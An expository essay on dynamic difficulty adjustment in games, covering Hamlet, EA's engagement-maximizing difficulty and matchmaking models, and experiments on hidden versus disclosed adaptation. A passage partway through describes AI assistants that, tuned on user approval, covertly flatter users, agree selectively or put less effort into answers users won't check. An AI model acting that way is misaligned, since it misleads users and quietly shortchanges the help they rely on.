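# Dynamic difficulty adjustment in games and its lessons for AI assistants trained to satisfy users

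## How games adjust difficulty to the player

Dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) automatically changes a video game's challenge in response to how a player behaves or performs. *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (2004), by Robin Hunicke and Vernell Chapman, uses a typical example to explain Hamlet, a system they were building at Northwestern University to make such changes as seamlessly as possible. In Case Closed, a scenario for the engine of the shooter *Half-Life*, a player reaches her second fight with 45 percent of her health left and faces four enemies. She dies, tries again and dies again, often with most of the enemies still standing. Hamlet then leaves a health pack in the scene, strengthens her ammunition or makes the enemies shoot less accurately. If she keeps failing, it weakens the enemies still to appear, puts more supplies on the bodies of those she kills, and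 replaces the type of enemy that was due with one she has beaten before.

The case for adjusting difficulty automatically rests on differences between players. A single level of difficulty cannot fit everyone, as Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga (2020) argue in *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames*, and a menu with a few levels still leaves some players without a suitable one. People also learn at different speeds, so a setting that suited a player in the first hour may bore her by the fifth.

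### The adjustment loop

DDA is a feedback loop, like a thermostat. The game measures something about the player, compares it with a target, changes a setting, and measures again. The idea is older than its use in commercial games. Tripathi and Kapralos (2026), in *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, trace it to teaching programs from 1969 onward, which followed rules such as "if accuracy drops below 70%, reduce presentation speed by 20%."

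Which variables to measure depends on what counts as success or failure in the game. For *Pac-Man*, researchers have counted how often the player bumps into walls, presses keys and switches direction. For the team battle game *Defense of the Ancients*, they have used deaths, towers destroyed and the level reached, each measured against time. According to Sepulveda and colleagues, three to five such variables are enough in most studies. Some systems also monitor the player's body. *Design Process of a Self Adaptive Smart Serious Games Ecosystem* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists heart rate and emotional signals alongside error rates and completion times.

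The software then turns these counts into an estimate of how the player is doing. One simple method that Sepulveda and colleagues give is a ratio:

performance = current performance ÷ expected performance at that point in the game

Suppose a player suited to the game's difficulty would have beaten ten enemies by minute five, and the actual player has beaten seven, a ratio of 0.7. If the developer accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, then 0.7 means the game is too hard for this player, so the software makes it easier. Without this margin, the game would never stop adjusting, because nobody hits exactly 1.

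Such an estimate requires a history of play, as *Minibal* (2026) points out in a survey of earlier methods. A new player has none, so developers usually start from their testers' average results and let the game adapt quickly at first. The estimate also doesn't show why a player fails. Someone who keeps dying may have poor aim, have misunderstood a rule, or be trying a reckless plan for fun, and a system that counts deaths will give the same health pack in all three cases. Tripathi and Kapralos's main criticism of DDA in games is that it responds quickly to shallow signals but cannot diagnose why someone struggles.

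The target gets less attention than the rest of the loop, though it matters a great deal. Sepulveda and colleagues rank three sources for a figure such as the ten enemies, from worst to best: the developer's own guess, many runs of the game by a computer player of average skill, and the records of human testers who said in a survey that they had fun. With the last method, the developer makes one group's enjoyment part of the standard the game uses to measure everyone else.

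There remains the change itself, and here developers have a wide choice.

- **Enemies.** The game can alter their number, health, accuracy or behaviour. A watchtower in a stealth game, for instance, can sweep its light in a more predictable pattern.
- **Supplies.** The game can give more to a player in trouble. *Half-Life 2* does this with the contents of its crates, as Destructoid's *Good Idea, Bad Idea* reports.
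- **Time.** Denisova and Cairns (2015) altered a countdown so that it ran faster or slower according to the player's performance, without telling the players.
- **Layout.** Jennings-Teats, Smith and Wardrip-Fruin (2010), in *Polymorph*, objected that nearly all DDA consisted of tweaking basic parameters, and proposed to adjust difficulty by generating the level itself.
- **The opponent.** AlphaDDA, which *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes, is a variant of the board-game program AlphaZero. It judges from the current position how the game is going and, when it needs to play worse, looks ahead through fewer possible continuations or switches off more of its own neural network at random.

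The size and timing of an adjustment matter as much as which parameter it changes. If the system corrects too strongly, the game can swing between too hard and too easy, which designers call rubber banding. Sepulveda and colleagues recommend limiting how far and how often a variable may move, and making larger changes while the player is dead, while a new scene loads, or in places the player has not yet seen. This advice helps keep the difficulty stable and also helps hide the adjustments from the player, which they describe as the biggest challenge.

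### Hamlet

Hamlet implements the loop with mathematics that Hunicke and Chapman borrowed from inventory theory, the branch of operations research that helps a warehouse avoid running out of stock. Health is the stock and damage is the demand, so the player is in trouble when damage is about to exceed the remaining health. Hunicke and Chapman called repeated trouble of this kind "flailing".

The calculation is short. Hamlet records the damage that a player takes from moment to moment. Let μ be the average damage per unit of time and σ its standard deviation. After a time t the total damage has mean μt and variance σ²t, and by the central limit theorem it roughly follows a bell curve. For a player with z points of health, the probability of running out is then

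P(shortfall) = 1 − Φ((z − μt) / (σ√t))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Some invented numbers make it concrete. A player has 45 points of health and loses 3 points a second on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Ten seconds ahead, the probability of a shortfall is about 21 percent, and fifteen seconds ahead it is 50 percent. A health pack worth 15 points brings the ten-second figure down to about 6 percent. Halving the damage of every hit brings it below a tenth of one percent. Small changes to one parameter can thus decide a fight, which is also why they are easy to hide.

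The formula assumes that the chance of a hit stays constant and that one hit does not make the next more likely. Neither assumption holds in a firefight, since a player caught in the open tends to take several hits in a row. Hunicke and Chapman called the result a crude indicator but thought it was good enough, because a game has to compute it while running.

When Hamlet predicts trouble for the player, it can intervene in two ways. Reactive actions change what is already on screen, such as an attacking enemy's accuracy. They work at once, but the player may notice that an enemy has become strangely incompetent. Proactive actions change enemies and supplies that have not yet appeared. The player is less likely to notice these, but their effect is harder to predict, and a wrong guess may require a reactive correction later. Hamlet was also meant to assign each intervention a penalty based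 on how often the player had died, how far she had got and how often the system had already helped.

Hunicke and Chapman sketched two policies for the same adjustment system. The "comfort zone" policy keeps a player at around 50 percent health, with occasional dips towards 25 and peaks near 75. The "discomfort zone" policy, for experienced players, keeps the player fighting back from 15 or 20 percent health most of the time. The mathematics doesn't favour either policy, so the designer decides what the player should feel and the system adjusts the game towards that.

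Hunicke returned to the subject in "The case for dynamic difficulty adjustment in games" (2005). In *Reframing Game Difficulty in Player-Game Interaction*, Guo (2024) treats this paper as the first well-known work in the field. According to Sepulveda and colleagues, it added the observation that adjustment can improve a player's experience without sophisticated AI.

### Flow theory

The usual reason for matching challenge to skill is flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for being wholly absorbed in an activity and enjoying it for its own sake. *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues, 2016) lists the conditions for flow, among them clear goals, immediate feedback, a sense of control, and a match between the challenge and the person's skills. Game designers focus on the match. They draw it as a diagonal band, the flow channel, on a chart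 with skill on the horizontal axis and challenge on the vertical. A player is anxious above the band and bored below it, so the challenge has to grow with her skill. DDA seems the obvious tool for keeping each player inside the band.

Designers have built more on flow theory than it supports. Guo's review of 134 papers finds that most DDA research takes flow as its foundation and goal with little scrutiny, and that some studies reduce "balance" to a success rate of 50 percent, a number that doesn't come from flow theory. Some experiments have found that players prefer games easier than a balanced challenge, while in another study experienced players objected when challenge disappeared. Researchers also disagree about how strongly the match between challenge and skill contributes to flow, and they have no reliable way to detect flow except by asking people. Guo still finds good evidence for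 one claim, that the flow channel helps to prevent the worst experiences, and this seems a fair reading. Flow theory gives designers a reason to help a player who has died nine times in the same room, but hardly any guidance on whether she should then win half her fights or four fifths of them.

### Menus, fixed curves and matchmaking

Difficulty menus and fixed difficulty curves also fit difficulty to players and are easily confused with DDA, but neither adjusts the game in response to the player's performance. With a difficulty menu, the player chooses the difficulty, usually before play begins. A fixed difficulty curve makes the game harder over time at the same rate for everyone, so a player who fails ten times meets the same next level as one who never failed.

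Skill-based matchmaking, which chooses opponents of similar measured ability for online matches, is closer to DDA. Both measure players and act automatically, but matchmaking acts before the round starts and doesn't change the game's rules or enemies. Guo excludes it from DDA under a strict definition but would include it under a looser one that covers a player's whole long-term relationship with a game. The strict definition is more useful because the difficulty in matchmaking comes from another person, who has her own interests in the match.

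### Who knows, and what the adjustment is for

Games that use the same adjustment loop can differ in what their players know about it. Hidden adjustment is adjustment that the developer does not tell players about and does not intend them to notice. With disclosed adjustment, the developer tells players that it exists, and sometimes how it works. In an experiment reported in *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games*, Denisova and Cairns told some players nothing about an adaptive timer, told others only that it responded to their performance, and told a third group exactly what it did. Players may also notice an adjustment that nobody announced, or fail to notice one they read about on the box.

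Games can let players adjust the difficulty themselves, either through the familiar menu or through a choice within the game world. Smeddinck and colleagues built a game about a flying bird in which the player picked the length of a jetpack boost at the start of each round, and a longer boost made the round harder. The designer Ernest Adams suggested in Game Developer's *The Designer's Notebook* (2008) that difficulty set by the player might be preferable to purely dynamic adjustment.

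*Too Hard, Too Easy, Just Right* (2026) summarizes early work on DDA as holding that adjustment should be unobtrusive, fair and consistent with the user's agency. Hiding adjustments conflicts with agency, because a player can hardly accept or refuse a change she doesn't know about.

The other difference is the developer's aim, which may be for people to enjoy the game, keep coming back, or spend money. The literature often mentions these aims together. Sepulveda and colleagues begin with fun and end their abstract with the effects on player retention (the share of users who are still active after a given time) and monetization. For a good game, the aims may well coincide. But a game that sells extra lives could earn more by leaving a level slightly too hard, and the adjustment loop would work just as well for that target.

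The aims call for different measurements. Satisfaction is how much people say they like a product, in ratings, surveys or stated preferences. Engagement is how much they use it, measured by time spent, rounds played or return visits. A player who stays up until three because she can't bear to stop on a defeat adds to engagement but may report low satisfaction the next day. Neither measure shows whether the adjustment was good for her. Tripathi and Kapralos judge that DDA systems optimized engagement more than learning, which is a loss in a training game but perhaps not in a game played to pass the time. Hunicke and Chapman planned to count Hamlet a success if it kept players alive longer while heart-rate monitors showed them equally aroused over time. That test would not have shown whether players liked the help, benefited from it or knew about it.

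The same questions arise for AI assistants, which answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Developers train and select the underlying models partly on user approval signals, meaning users' ratings, preferences or behaviour. An assistant tuned in this way may, without saying so, agree more readily with one user than with another, praise one person's draft more warmly, or put less effort into an answer that the user seems unlikely to check. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Covert adaptation is an undisclosed change in what a system gives a particular user because of something about that user. Either can occur without the other. An assistant might flatter everyone equally, or it might quietly shorten its explanations for an expert without flattering anyone. Hidden difficulty adjustment is a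 form of covert adaptation that game developers have more than twenty years of experience with.

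## Mathematical models of engagement

With Hamlet, a designer decided how comfortable the player should be, and the software kept her at that level. A developer can instead have a computer work out which settings maximize engagement. In 2017, researchers at Electronic Arts (EA), one of the largest game publishers, published two models that do this, one for setting the difficulty of levels and one for choosing opponents. Both models account for whether the player keeps playing or quits, but neither includes a term for whether she enjoys the game.

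### Difficulty chosen to maximize rounds

In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier systems, including Hamlet, helped a player through immediate difficulty but did not account for how that help affected the rest of her time in the game. Their model covers games in which a player must win each level to unlock the next. It describes her position with two numbers, her current level and her current attempt at it. After each round, she wins and moves to the first attempt at the next level, loses and tries again, or churns, meaning she leaves for good. In the data, they counted seven days without play as churn.

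The quantity to maximize is the number of rounds she can be expected to play before she leaves or finishes the game:

R(k, t) = 1 + w · (1 − cW) · R(k+1, 1) + (1 − w) · (1 − cL) · R(k, t+1)

- **R(k, t)** is the expected number of rounds from attempt t at level k onwards, including the round about to start.
- **w** is her chance of winning that round, which the developer can change within limits.
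- **cW** is the chance that she quits after winning it.
- **cL** is the chance that she quits after losing it.

All three probabilities can vary by level and attempt. The 1 counts the upcoming round, and quitting needs no term because it adds no further rounds. The paper's equation has R(k+1, t) instead of the R(k+1, 1) used above. This must be an error, because in both the paper's text and its formula for levelling up, a winner moves to the first attempt at the next level.

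Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards from the end of the game. Finishing the last level is worth zero, since no rounds follow it. Xue and colleagues also gave any position from the thirtieth attempt onwards a fixed value of 1, partly to stop the optimization from keeping a player on one level for an unrealistic number of attempts.

The equation is linear in w, so the best value of w always lies at one end of the permitted range. If a player who has just won is expected to play more rounds than one who has just lost, after allowing for the chance that each quits immediately, the best level is the easiest available. Otherwise it is the hardest. The moderate challenge that flow theory recommends never beats both extremes. This result depends on an assumption Xue and colleagues state in passing, that the quitting rates do not depend on the win rate, so players in the model are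 as likely to quit after losing on a nearly hopeless board as after losing on a fair one.

### A worked example

To illustrate what the goal favours, suppose players quit after 2 percent of wins and 10 percent of losses, on every level and every attempt, and ignore the cap of thirty. Suppose also that only two levels remain and the chance of winning each round is 50 percent. On the last level, the expected number of rounds, R, satisfies R = 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × R, which gives 1.82. On the level before it, R = 1 + 0.5 × 0.98 × 1.82 + 0.5 × 0.9 × R, which gives 3.44. If the levels never run out, the expected number of rounds is the same at every level and equals one divided by the chance of quitting after a round.

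| Chance of winning each round | Expected rounds, two levels left | Chance of finishing both levels | Expected rounds, endless levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.16 | 96% | 35.7 |
| 50% | 3.44 | 81% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 7.98 | 27% | 10.9 |

With two levels left, the best policy is to keep the player from advancing. She then plays almost four times as many rounds as she would in the easy game, and she will probably quit before the end. With endless levels, the same goal favours easy wins for the same player, because a win no longer leaves her fewer levels to play and a loss is five times as likely as a win to make her quit.

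A developer who can set each level's difficulty separately does better still by combining the two. A player who could never win would play nine more rounds on average after a loss (a 90 percent chance of staying, times ten rounds). It is therefore worth letting the player win only if she would average more than about 9.2 rounds from the next level on. With win chances limited to between 10 and 90 percent, this makes every level easy except the last three, where the player loses nine times out of ten. Measured by rounds played, the best possible design is a pleasant game that becomes nearly impossible just before the end.

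Xue and colleagues chose the number of rounds played as their goal partly because it rules out solutions that rush players to the end by making the game too easy. The goal does rule these out, but by rewarding repetition.

### What EA put into a live game

EA deployed the model in a mobile match-three game, in which the player swaps neighbouring pieces to line up three of a kind. The game had more than two hundred levels, so most players were far from the end. Xue and colleagues estimated the quitting rates from past play, using only the level and the attempt number, and computed the best win rates in advance.

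Xue and colleagues changed the difficulty by choosing the number, from 0 to 99, that determines how the pieces are arranged at the start of a round. On one level, players won 75 percent of the time with the easiest starting board and 15 percent with the hardest. These extremes set the limits on w. At the start of each round, the game requested a board from EA's server, which picked at random among the five that best fitted the computed win rate. The researchers chose this method partly because players could not see it. They argued that an easier goal for the level would have been obvious on a second try and would have spoiled the sense of accomplishment.

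The deployed system lengthened play in EA's field experiments. The paper does not report how often the system made levels easier and how often harder, so it doesn't show whether any player encountered the stalling policy from the worked example. It does mention that when the system kept recommending an easier board for a level, designers could respond by making that level easier for everyone.

EA also patented a broader version, which later became a subject of dispute with players. According to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323*, the method uses a player's own record to predict how likely they are to stop playing, and modifies the game accordingly. In some versions, the player cannot detect the change. The live system in the 2017 paper was less personal, since it treated all players on the same attempt at the same level the same way.

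A system can adjust difficulty for engagement without modeling the whole game. Mi and Gao (2025), in *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, built one that leaves a player alone at first, then tracks how long she plays in each unit of time and changes the difficulty if her playing time keeps falling. They tested it on 100 people with small games in seven genres. People played longer with the adjustment than without it, and scored higher on a questionnaire about absorption and immersion. Both measures reflect involvement rather than satisfaction. Mi and Gao also advise against directly altering a player's visible attributes, because that would reveal the adjustment.

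### Opponents chosen by the risk of quitting

EA's other model replaces the difficulty of a level with the strength of an opponent. Skill-based matchmaking assumes that even matches are best. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) questioned this assumption in *EOMM*, short for engagement-optimized matchmaking. Four of them also worked on the difficulty model. The paper begins with data from one of EA's competitive games on how many players stopped playing for at least seven days, grouped by the results of their last three matches.

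Between 2.6 and 2.7 percent of players stopped playing after two losses and then a win, compared with 3.7 percent after three wins, 4.9 percent after two wins and then a loss, and 5.1 percent after three losses. Both the latest result and the earlier ones matter, since a win does more to keep a player who has been losing than one who has been winning.

The method turns this into a sum for every possible pair of waiting players:

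risk of a pair = Σ P(result) × (risk that one player quits after that result + risk that the other does)

The sum is over win, loss and draw, with probabilities calculated from the players' skill ratings. A standard algorithm then pairs everyone in the queue to minimize the total risk.

The figures above can be applied to a match between a player who has lost twice and one who has won twice, ignoring draws. The two players' risks add up to about 7.6 percentage points if the first player wins and 8.8 if she loses again. The expected total is 8.2 for an even match and about 7.8 for one she has an 80 percent chance of winning. The system would therefore look for a weaker opponent for her, preferably one on a winning run. That opponent would probably lose, but her loss would add less to the combined risk than the first player's win would remove.

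Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues also worked out when even matching is the best policy. Suppose a player's risk of quitting depends only on the result of the coming match. If the two players' combined risk is lower after a draw than after a win and a loss, even matching is best, as long as close skill makes draws more likely. If the combined risk is higher after a draw, even matching is the worst policy. In their data, close skill hardly mattered under this assumption, because about 20 percent of matches ended in draws regardless of the skill gap. If the risk depends only on how the player felt before the match, random pairing does as well as any other policy.

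Engagement-optimized matchmaking was tested only in simulation, with skill ratings and quitting rates estimated from 36.9 million matches. A player counted as lost if she didn't play again within eight hours. Averaged over pools of different sizes, the method kept about 0.7 percent more players per round than pairing evenly matched players, though in the smallest pool, of 100 players, it kept slightly fewer. A policy designed to lose as many players as possible kept only 1 to 2 percent fewer than the optimized one. By these figures, the choice of opponent has a small effect on how many players stay.

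The paper compounds the result from 0.7 percent a round to 15 percent over twenty rounds. This overstates the effect, because about half the remaining simulated players left after each round and very few would have reached the twentieth.

The same algorithm could optimize for other goals, and Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues mention playing time and spending as alternatives. *Level Up*, a 2019 study with a similar aim, replaced the win-loss record with a hidden state of engagement inferred from how people played, and chose matches to maximize play.

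### Matching over many rounds

Minimizing the risk that players quit after the next match is short-sighted in the way Xue and colleagues criticized, because each match also changes who will be in the queue afterwards. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei optimize the whole sequence of matches in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (Management Science, 2026).

In the simplest version of the model, players are either strong or weak. A strong player always beats a weak one, players of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and anyone who loses twice in a row quits. If players always face equals, someone who won her last match will play an average of five more matches after the next one, and someone who lost will play three.

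The best policy is to pair, as often as possible, strong players who have just lost with weak players who have just won. The strong player would quit after another loss but is certain to win. The weak player is certain to lose but will stay for at least one more match because she won her last one. No one quits after these matches, whereas matching players of equal skill would have made half of those strong players quit immediately.

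The gain is largest when the queue starts with equal numbers of these two types and no one else. Each such pair then plays twelve further rounds instead of eight. This is the 50 percent improvement that the publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), attributes to "certain theoretical conditions".

The total hides opposite effects on the two players. In the model, the strong player's further rounds rise from three to nine, while the weak player's fall from five to three. She now faces certain defeat after every win, so she reaches her second loss in a row sooner. The policy increases total engagement by making weak players, who already tended to lose, lose more often and quit sooner. Once strong players are plentiful, adding one weak player who has just won raises total play by nine rounds, although she plays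 only three of them herself.

Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei also prove that the largest possible gain never grows as the strong player's advantage shrinks, and that it falls to zero when the advantage does. In this model, the whole improvement over even matching comes from uneven matches. The researchers further prove that the benefit does not compound without limit. The weakest players have at most an even chance of winning against anyone, so some of them eventually hit a losing streak and quit. The next weakest are then in the same position.

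For a more realistic estimate, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei fitted a model with many skill levels to the results and departures of players on Lichess, an online chess site. In this analysis of 5.4 million matches, the best policy raised engagement by 4 to 6 percent over even matching. Under other assumptions about the initial mix of players, the gain ranged from about 3 to 7 percent. They calculated these gains from past games and did not try the policy on live players. The estimates depend on the assumptions that a player's relative skill stays fixed and that people would quit at the same rates under the new policy as under the old one.

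Random pairing did worse than even matching in all of these calculations, by 1 to 8 percent. Uneven matches keep people playing only when they come at the right moment, with the easy win reserved for a player who is close to leaving.

The study applies the same reasoning to two practices that players often resent. Letting people pay for an advantage may raise engagement where most players are weak, because the buyers become strong enough to be useful in uneven matches. It lowers engagement where at least half are already strong. Bots, or computer-controlled opponents, can give a losing player a win without making another human lose. Better matching reduces the need for bots, but the size of the reduction is unclear. It is 15 percent in the conference summary by Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) and 3 percent in the abstract of the published paper.

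### Where engagement and even matches part

"Fairness and engagement are not always the same thing," Xiao Lei says in the INFORMS announcement, adding that careful matchmaking can extend play "without sacrificing overall balance". The second remark is hard to reconcile with the simple model, where the gain depends on matches whose winner is known beforehand. It makes more sense if balance means an even share of wins over many matches, which does not require the individual matches to be even. A player may win half her games because all of them were close, or because the system alternated between certain losses and certain wins.

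How much the two goals would diverge in a real game depends on what makes its players leave, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Match experiences affect interest*, an analysis of 42 days of server logs from a competitive game, found that weaker opponents reduced churn more than fair matches did, but that consecutive wins could increase it. This broadly agrees with EA's figures. In *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems?*, the matchmaking practitioner linxiagong reports nearly the opposite of EA's most striking number, saying that a sudden win after a losing streak often reduced retention. A system that simply followed such data, linxiagong warns, might prolong players' losing streaks.

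The two patterns could hold in different games. Both could also mislead, since a player who stops after a win may have been waiting for one before going to bed. Records of who left after which result do not show that the result caused them to leave, but an optimizer built on those records will treat the correlation as causal.

Similar methods can aim at fairness. *Dynamic Balancing and Matchmaking in Competitive Live-Service Games* (Li, Qu and Xu, 2026) presents a policy that prioritizes even outcomes. In a case study calibrated to data from the mobile game *Clash Royale*, the policy reduced the shortfall from that goal by more than 35 percent.

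The models also leave out what players know. The quitting rates from EA and Lichess describe how people reacted to wins and losses under the matchmaking or difficulty they were used to. A win or loss may feel different to a player who believes the company arranged it. If more players then quit, the policy that looked best on the old figures may no longer be best, even for a company that cares only about rounds played.

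## Laboratory experiments on hidden and disclosed adjustment

In a laboratory, researchers can vary what a game does independently of what players believe it does. The two are hard to separate in a released game. Researchers can adjust the game and say nothing, adjust it and explain how, or announce an adjustment that doesn't exist. By comparing players in these conditions, they can test whether adjustment has to stay hidden to work.

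Players who know they are being helped may resent it, or feel that a win with help doesn't count. Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues (2011) objected in *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play* that traditional ways of evening out skill can be too obvious and can change the nature of a game, and they proposed subtle help with aiming instead. Knowing about the help could also distort an experiment, since players may report a better experience simply because they expect one.

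### A timer nobody noticed

Denisova and Cairns, in *Adaptation in Digital Games* (2015), avoided both problems by adjusting the passage of time, which players perceive badly. Forty-two volunteers played a shooter called *Nightmares* and tried to score 300 points in 90 seconds. For 22 of them, the game compared their score with earlier testers' results four times during the round. It ran the countdown 1.4 times as fast if the player was ahead and slowed it by the same factor if the player was behind. A round that appeared to last 90 seconds could take from 72 to 108 seconds.

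No players reported noticing the adjustment, but those with the adaptive timer scored higher on an immersion questionnaire covering involvement, loss of awareness of one's surroundings, challenge and control. They averaged 121 on a scale from 31 to 155, compared with 113.5 for players with an ordinary clock. Players who gained time were no more immersed than those who lost it, so the effect didn't come simply from playing longer. The adjustment didn't erase differences in skill, since players whose clock ran fast still averaged more points (420) than those whose clock ran slow (358).

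Hidden adjustment can therefore improve a game for players who don't know about it. This experiment couldn't show whether the secrecy contributed to the improvement, because none of the players knew about the adjustment.

### True and false information

In 2019, Denisova and Cairns used the same game again with 120 players in six equal groups. Half the players had the adaptive timer and half had the ordinary one. Within each half, the researchers told a third of the players nothing about the timer, told a third briefly that it adapted, and gave a third a full explanation. Two thirds of the players with the ordinary timer therefore received false information.

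The adaptive timer and the information about it both raised immersion, and neither effect depended on the other. The researchers had expected players to be less immersed the more they knew about a real adaptation, perhaps because they would doubt its fairness.

A second experiment tested whether the result would hold with longer play and a more conventional adjustment. Sixty people played *Trick or Treat*, in which a girl recovers stolen candy from monsters over five levels. In the adaptive version, a player who collected most of the candy on one level got a harder version of the next, and one who collected the bare minimum got an easier version. Each death also lowered the difficulty by a step. The game adjusted difficulty by changing how far away the monsters could detect the girl, how much health she had and how hard she hit. The experimenters told half the players that the game adapted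 to them, whether or not it did. Everyone played two ten-minute sessions and filled in the immersion questionnaire after each.

| Share of the variation in immersion explained by | *Nightmares*, 120 players | *Trick or Treat*, 60 players |
|---|---|---|
| The adjustment | 16.4% | 16.0% |
| Information about it | 8.2% | 14.5% |
| Interaction between the two | 0.2% (not significant) | 3.1% (not significant) |

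Each percentage leaves out the variation that the other factors explain. The interaction in the bottom row is the most relevant to secrecy. It would have been large if adjustment worked only when hidden, because adjustment would then have helped the uninformed players and done little for the informed ones. The effect of the information did not fade in the second ten minutes, although the researchers had expected it to.

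In *Nightmares*, players who got the full explanation were clearly more immersed than those who heard nothing, but the gain from simply being told that the timer adapted was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09). The second experiment had only about fifteen players in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest interaction. An 80 percent chance of detecting one as large as the 3.1 percent in the table would have required roughly 250 players. The experiments make it unlikely that disclosure ruins this kind of adjustment, but disclosure may still weaken its effect slightly.

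The experiments also show that immersion is only loosely related to difficulty. In *Nightmares*, players with the adaptive timer felt more involved and more in control, but found the game as challenging as the other players did. In *Trick or Treat*, the adjustment raised immersion without significantly changing how many levels players finished or how often they died.

Information did affect performance in the timer game. Players who were told nothing scored 336 points on average, those who heard the brief statement 408, and those who heard the full explanation 384. The brief statement added more points than the adaptive timer, which raised the average from 346 to 406. Some players said they had tried to use the adaptation, for instance by stretching out their time, and a few watched the clock.

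### The placebo effect of claimed adaptation

Players who were falsely told that a game adapted felt more immersed than players of the identical game who were told nothing. This resembles the placebo effect in medicine, where a patient improves after a sham treatment because she expects it to help. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, had already found this effect with the commercial survival game *Don't Starve*. According to Vice, they falsely told 21 players that the game featured an "adaptive AI" that would design the map around their skill.

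*Don't Starve* generates its maps at random, so each player had some variation to interpret. Many thought the supposedly adaptive round was harder, while others thought it was easier and gave them more helpful items. GameSkinny reported that no participant found the two rounds equally difficult.

In their later experiments, Denisova and Cairns traced part of the effect to curiosity. Players who heard about an adaptation reported being more mentally involved in the game, and in both studies they also reported feeling more in control and less aware of their surroundings. People who believed the game was responding to them may have thought harder about what they were doing. The higher scores in *Nightmares* suggest that they weren't just being polite on the questionnaire, though a questionnaire alone can't show whether players felt more immersed or only said they did.

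All this is awkward for anyone who evaluates an adaptive system by asking people how much they like it. Suppose a developer adds an adjustment, announces it, and compares players' ratings with those for the old version. The difference combines the effect of the adjustment with the effect of the announcement. In a balanced experiment such as *Trick or Treat*, the size of each effect is proportional to the square root of its F statistic, which was 9.46 for the information and 10.66 for the adjustment. If the two effects simply add up, the announcement's share of the improvement is

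√9.46 ÷ (√9.46 + √10.66) ≈ 0.49

Almost half of the apparent benefit would have come from telling people about the adjustment. Play-testers are especially prone to this effect because they arrive expecting something new, and Denisova and Cairns advise researchers to describe games to them as neutrally as possible. Researchers therefore have a scientific reason to conceal the adjustment, but only until the test ends, since players can't respond to a description they never received.

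The effect also gives developers a reason to advertise adaptation they haven't built. Denisova and Cairns regard selling a game on a nonexistent feature as malicious and expect it to damage the developer's reputation, though the extra immersion arguably benefits a player who wants to be absorbed for an evening, whatever causes it.

Researchers have since looked for the same effect outside games. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles and some believed that an adaptive AI was supporting them. Some were told that the AI responded to signals from their bodies, a claim they couldn't check. Everyone got puzzles of the same difficulty and no help. Those who believed they had AI support expected to do better and rated their performance more highly afterwards,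 but they made about as many errors as the others.

Later results conflict. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people with a fake AI performed better and responded faster, even after the experimenters had told them to expect poor results. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected a computer mouse with supposed AI support to improve their performance, but after using it they neither performed better nor rated it more highly, possibly because they knew so well what a mouse feels like. If that explanation is right, false claims should work best for adaptations that users can't easily check, such as hidden adjustments in games.

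### Adjustment between two people

Participants in the *Trick or Treat* experiment generally considered the adaptation fair but had reservations about using it in multiplayer games. The stronger players lost nothing they cared about in a single-player game, because they had nobody to compare themselves with, but in a contest, helping one person puts another at a disadvantage. Multiplayer adjustment narrows the gap between human competitors instead of tuning computer-controlled enemies. *Crowd-Pleaser* (Baldwin, Johnson and Wyeth, 2016) examined it from the players' point of view.

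The best evidence for hiding adjustment comes from a dance game played in pairs. *Effects of balancing for physical abilities on player performance, experience and self-esteem* (Gerling, Miller and colleagues, 2014) compared three methods of balancing the game. The explicit method, which is common in commercial games, lowered self-esteem and the players' sense of connection to each other. Hidden balancing raised self-esteem and narrowed the gap in scores without changing the outcome of the game. A second study applied these results to pairs in which one player had a mobility disability and used a wheelchair, so that the two could compete on equal terms.

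The dance experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, however. Gerling and colleagues compared different methods of balancing, and the explicit one may have felt worse because of how it changed the dance rather than because players could see it. *Assistance in Games* (Lusty, 2026), a student dissertation, has the same problem. It compared versions of a platform game with no help, invisible help and visible help. Invisible help consistently improved the experience, but the result doesn't show how players would have felt about the same help if they had known about it.

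*How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?* (Sako, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025) varied automatic aiming help and its disclosure separately in one-on-one shooter matches among nine people, four of whom had upper-limb disabilities. The help reduced the average score gap between able-bodied and disabled players from 556 points to between 282 and 344. The disabled players won three to five matches with the help and at most one without it. Both groups, and 29 spectators who watched recordings, rated the assisted matches as fairer and more enjoyable.

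Disclosure made no notable difference to the scores or the ratings, but seven of the nine players thought that help should be disclosed. The disabled players saw no need to hide it, and the able-bodied novices wanted to know because it would help them accept losing. The skilled able-bodied players didn't mind either way, since they expected to win. Nine people are far too few to show that disclosure has no effect on enjoyment, but their answers do show that someone can enjoy a match equally with or without disclosure and still think she should be told. Enjoyment ratings alone would not have revealed that opinion.

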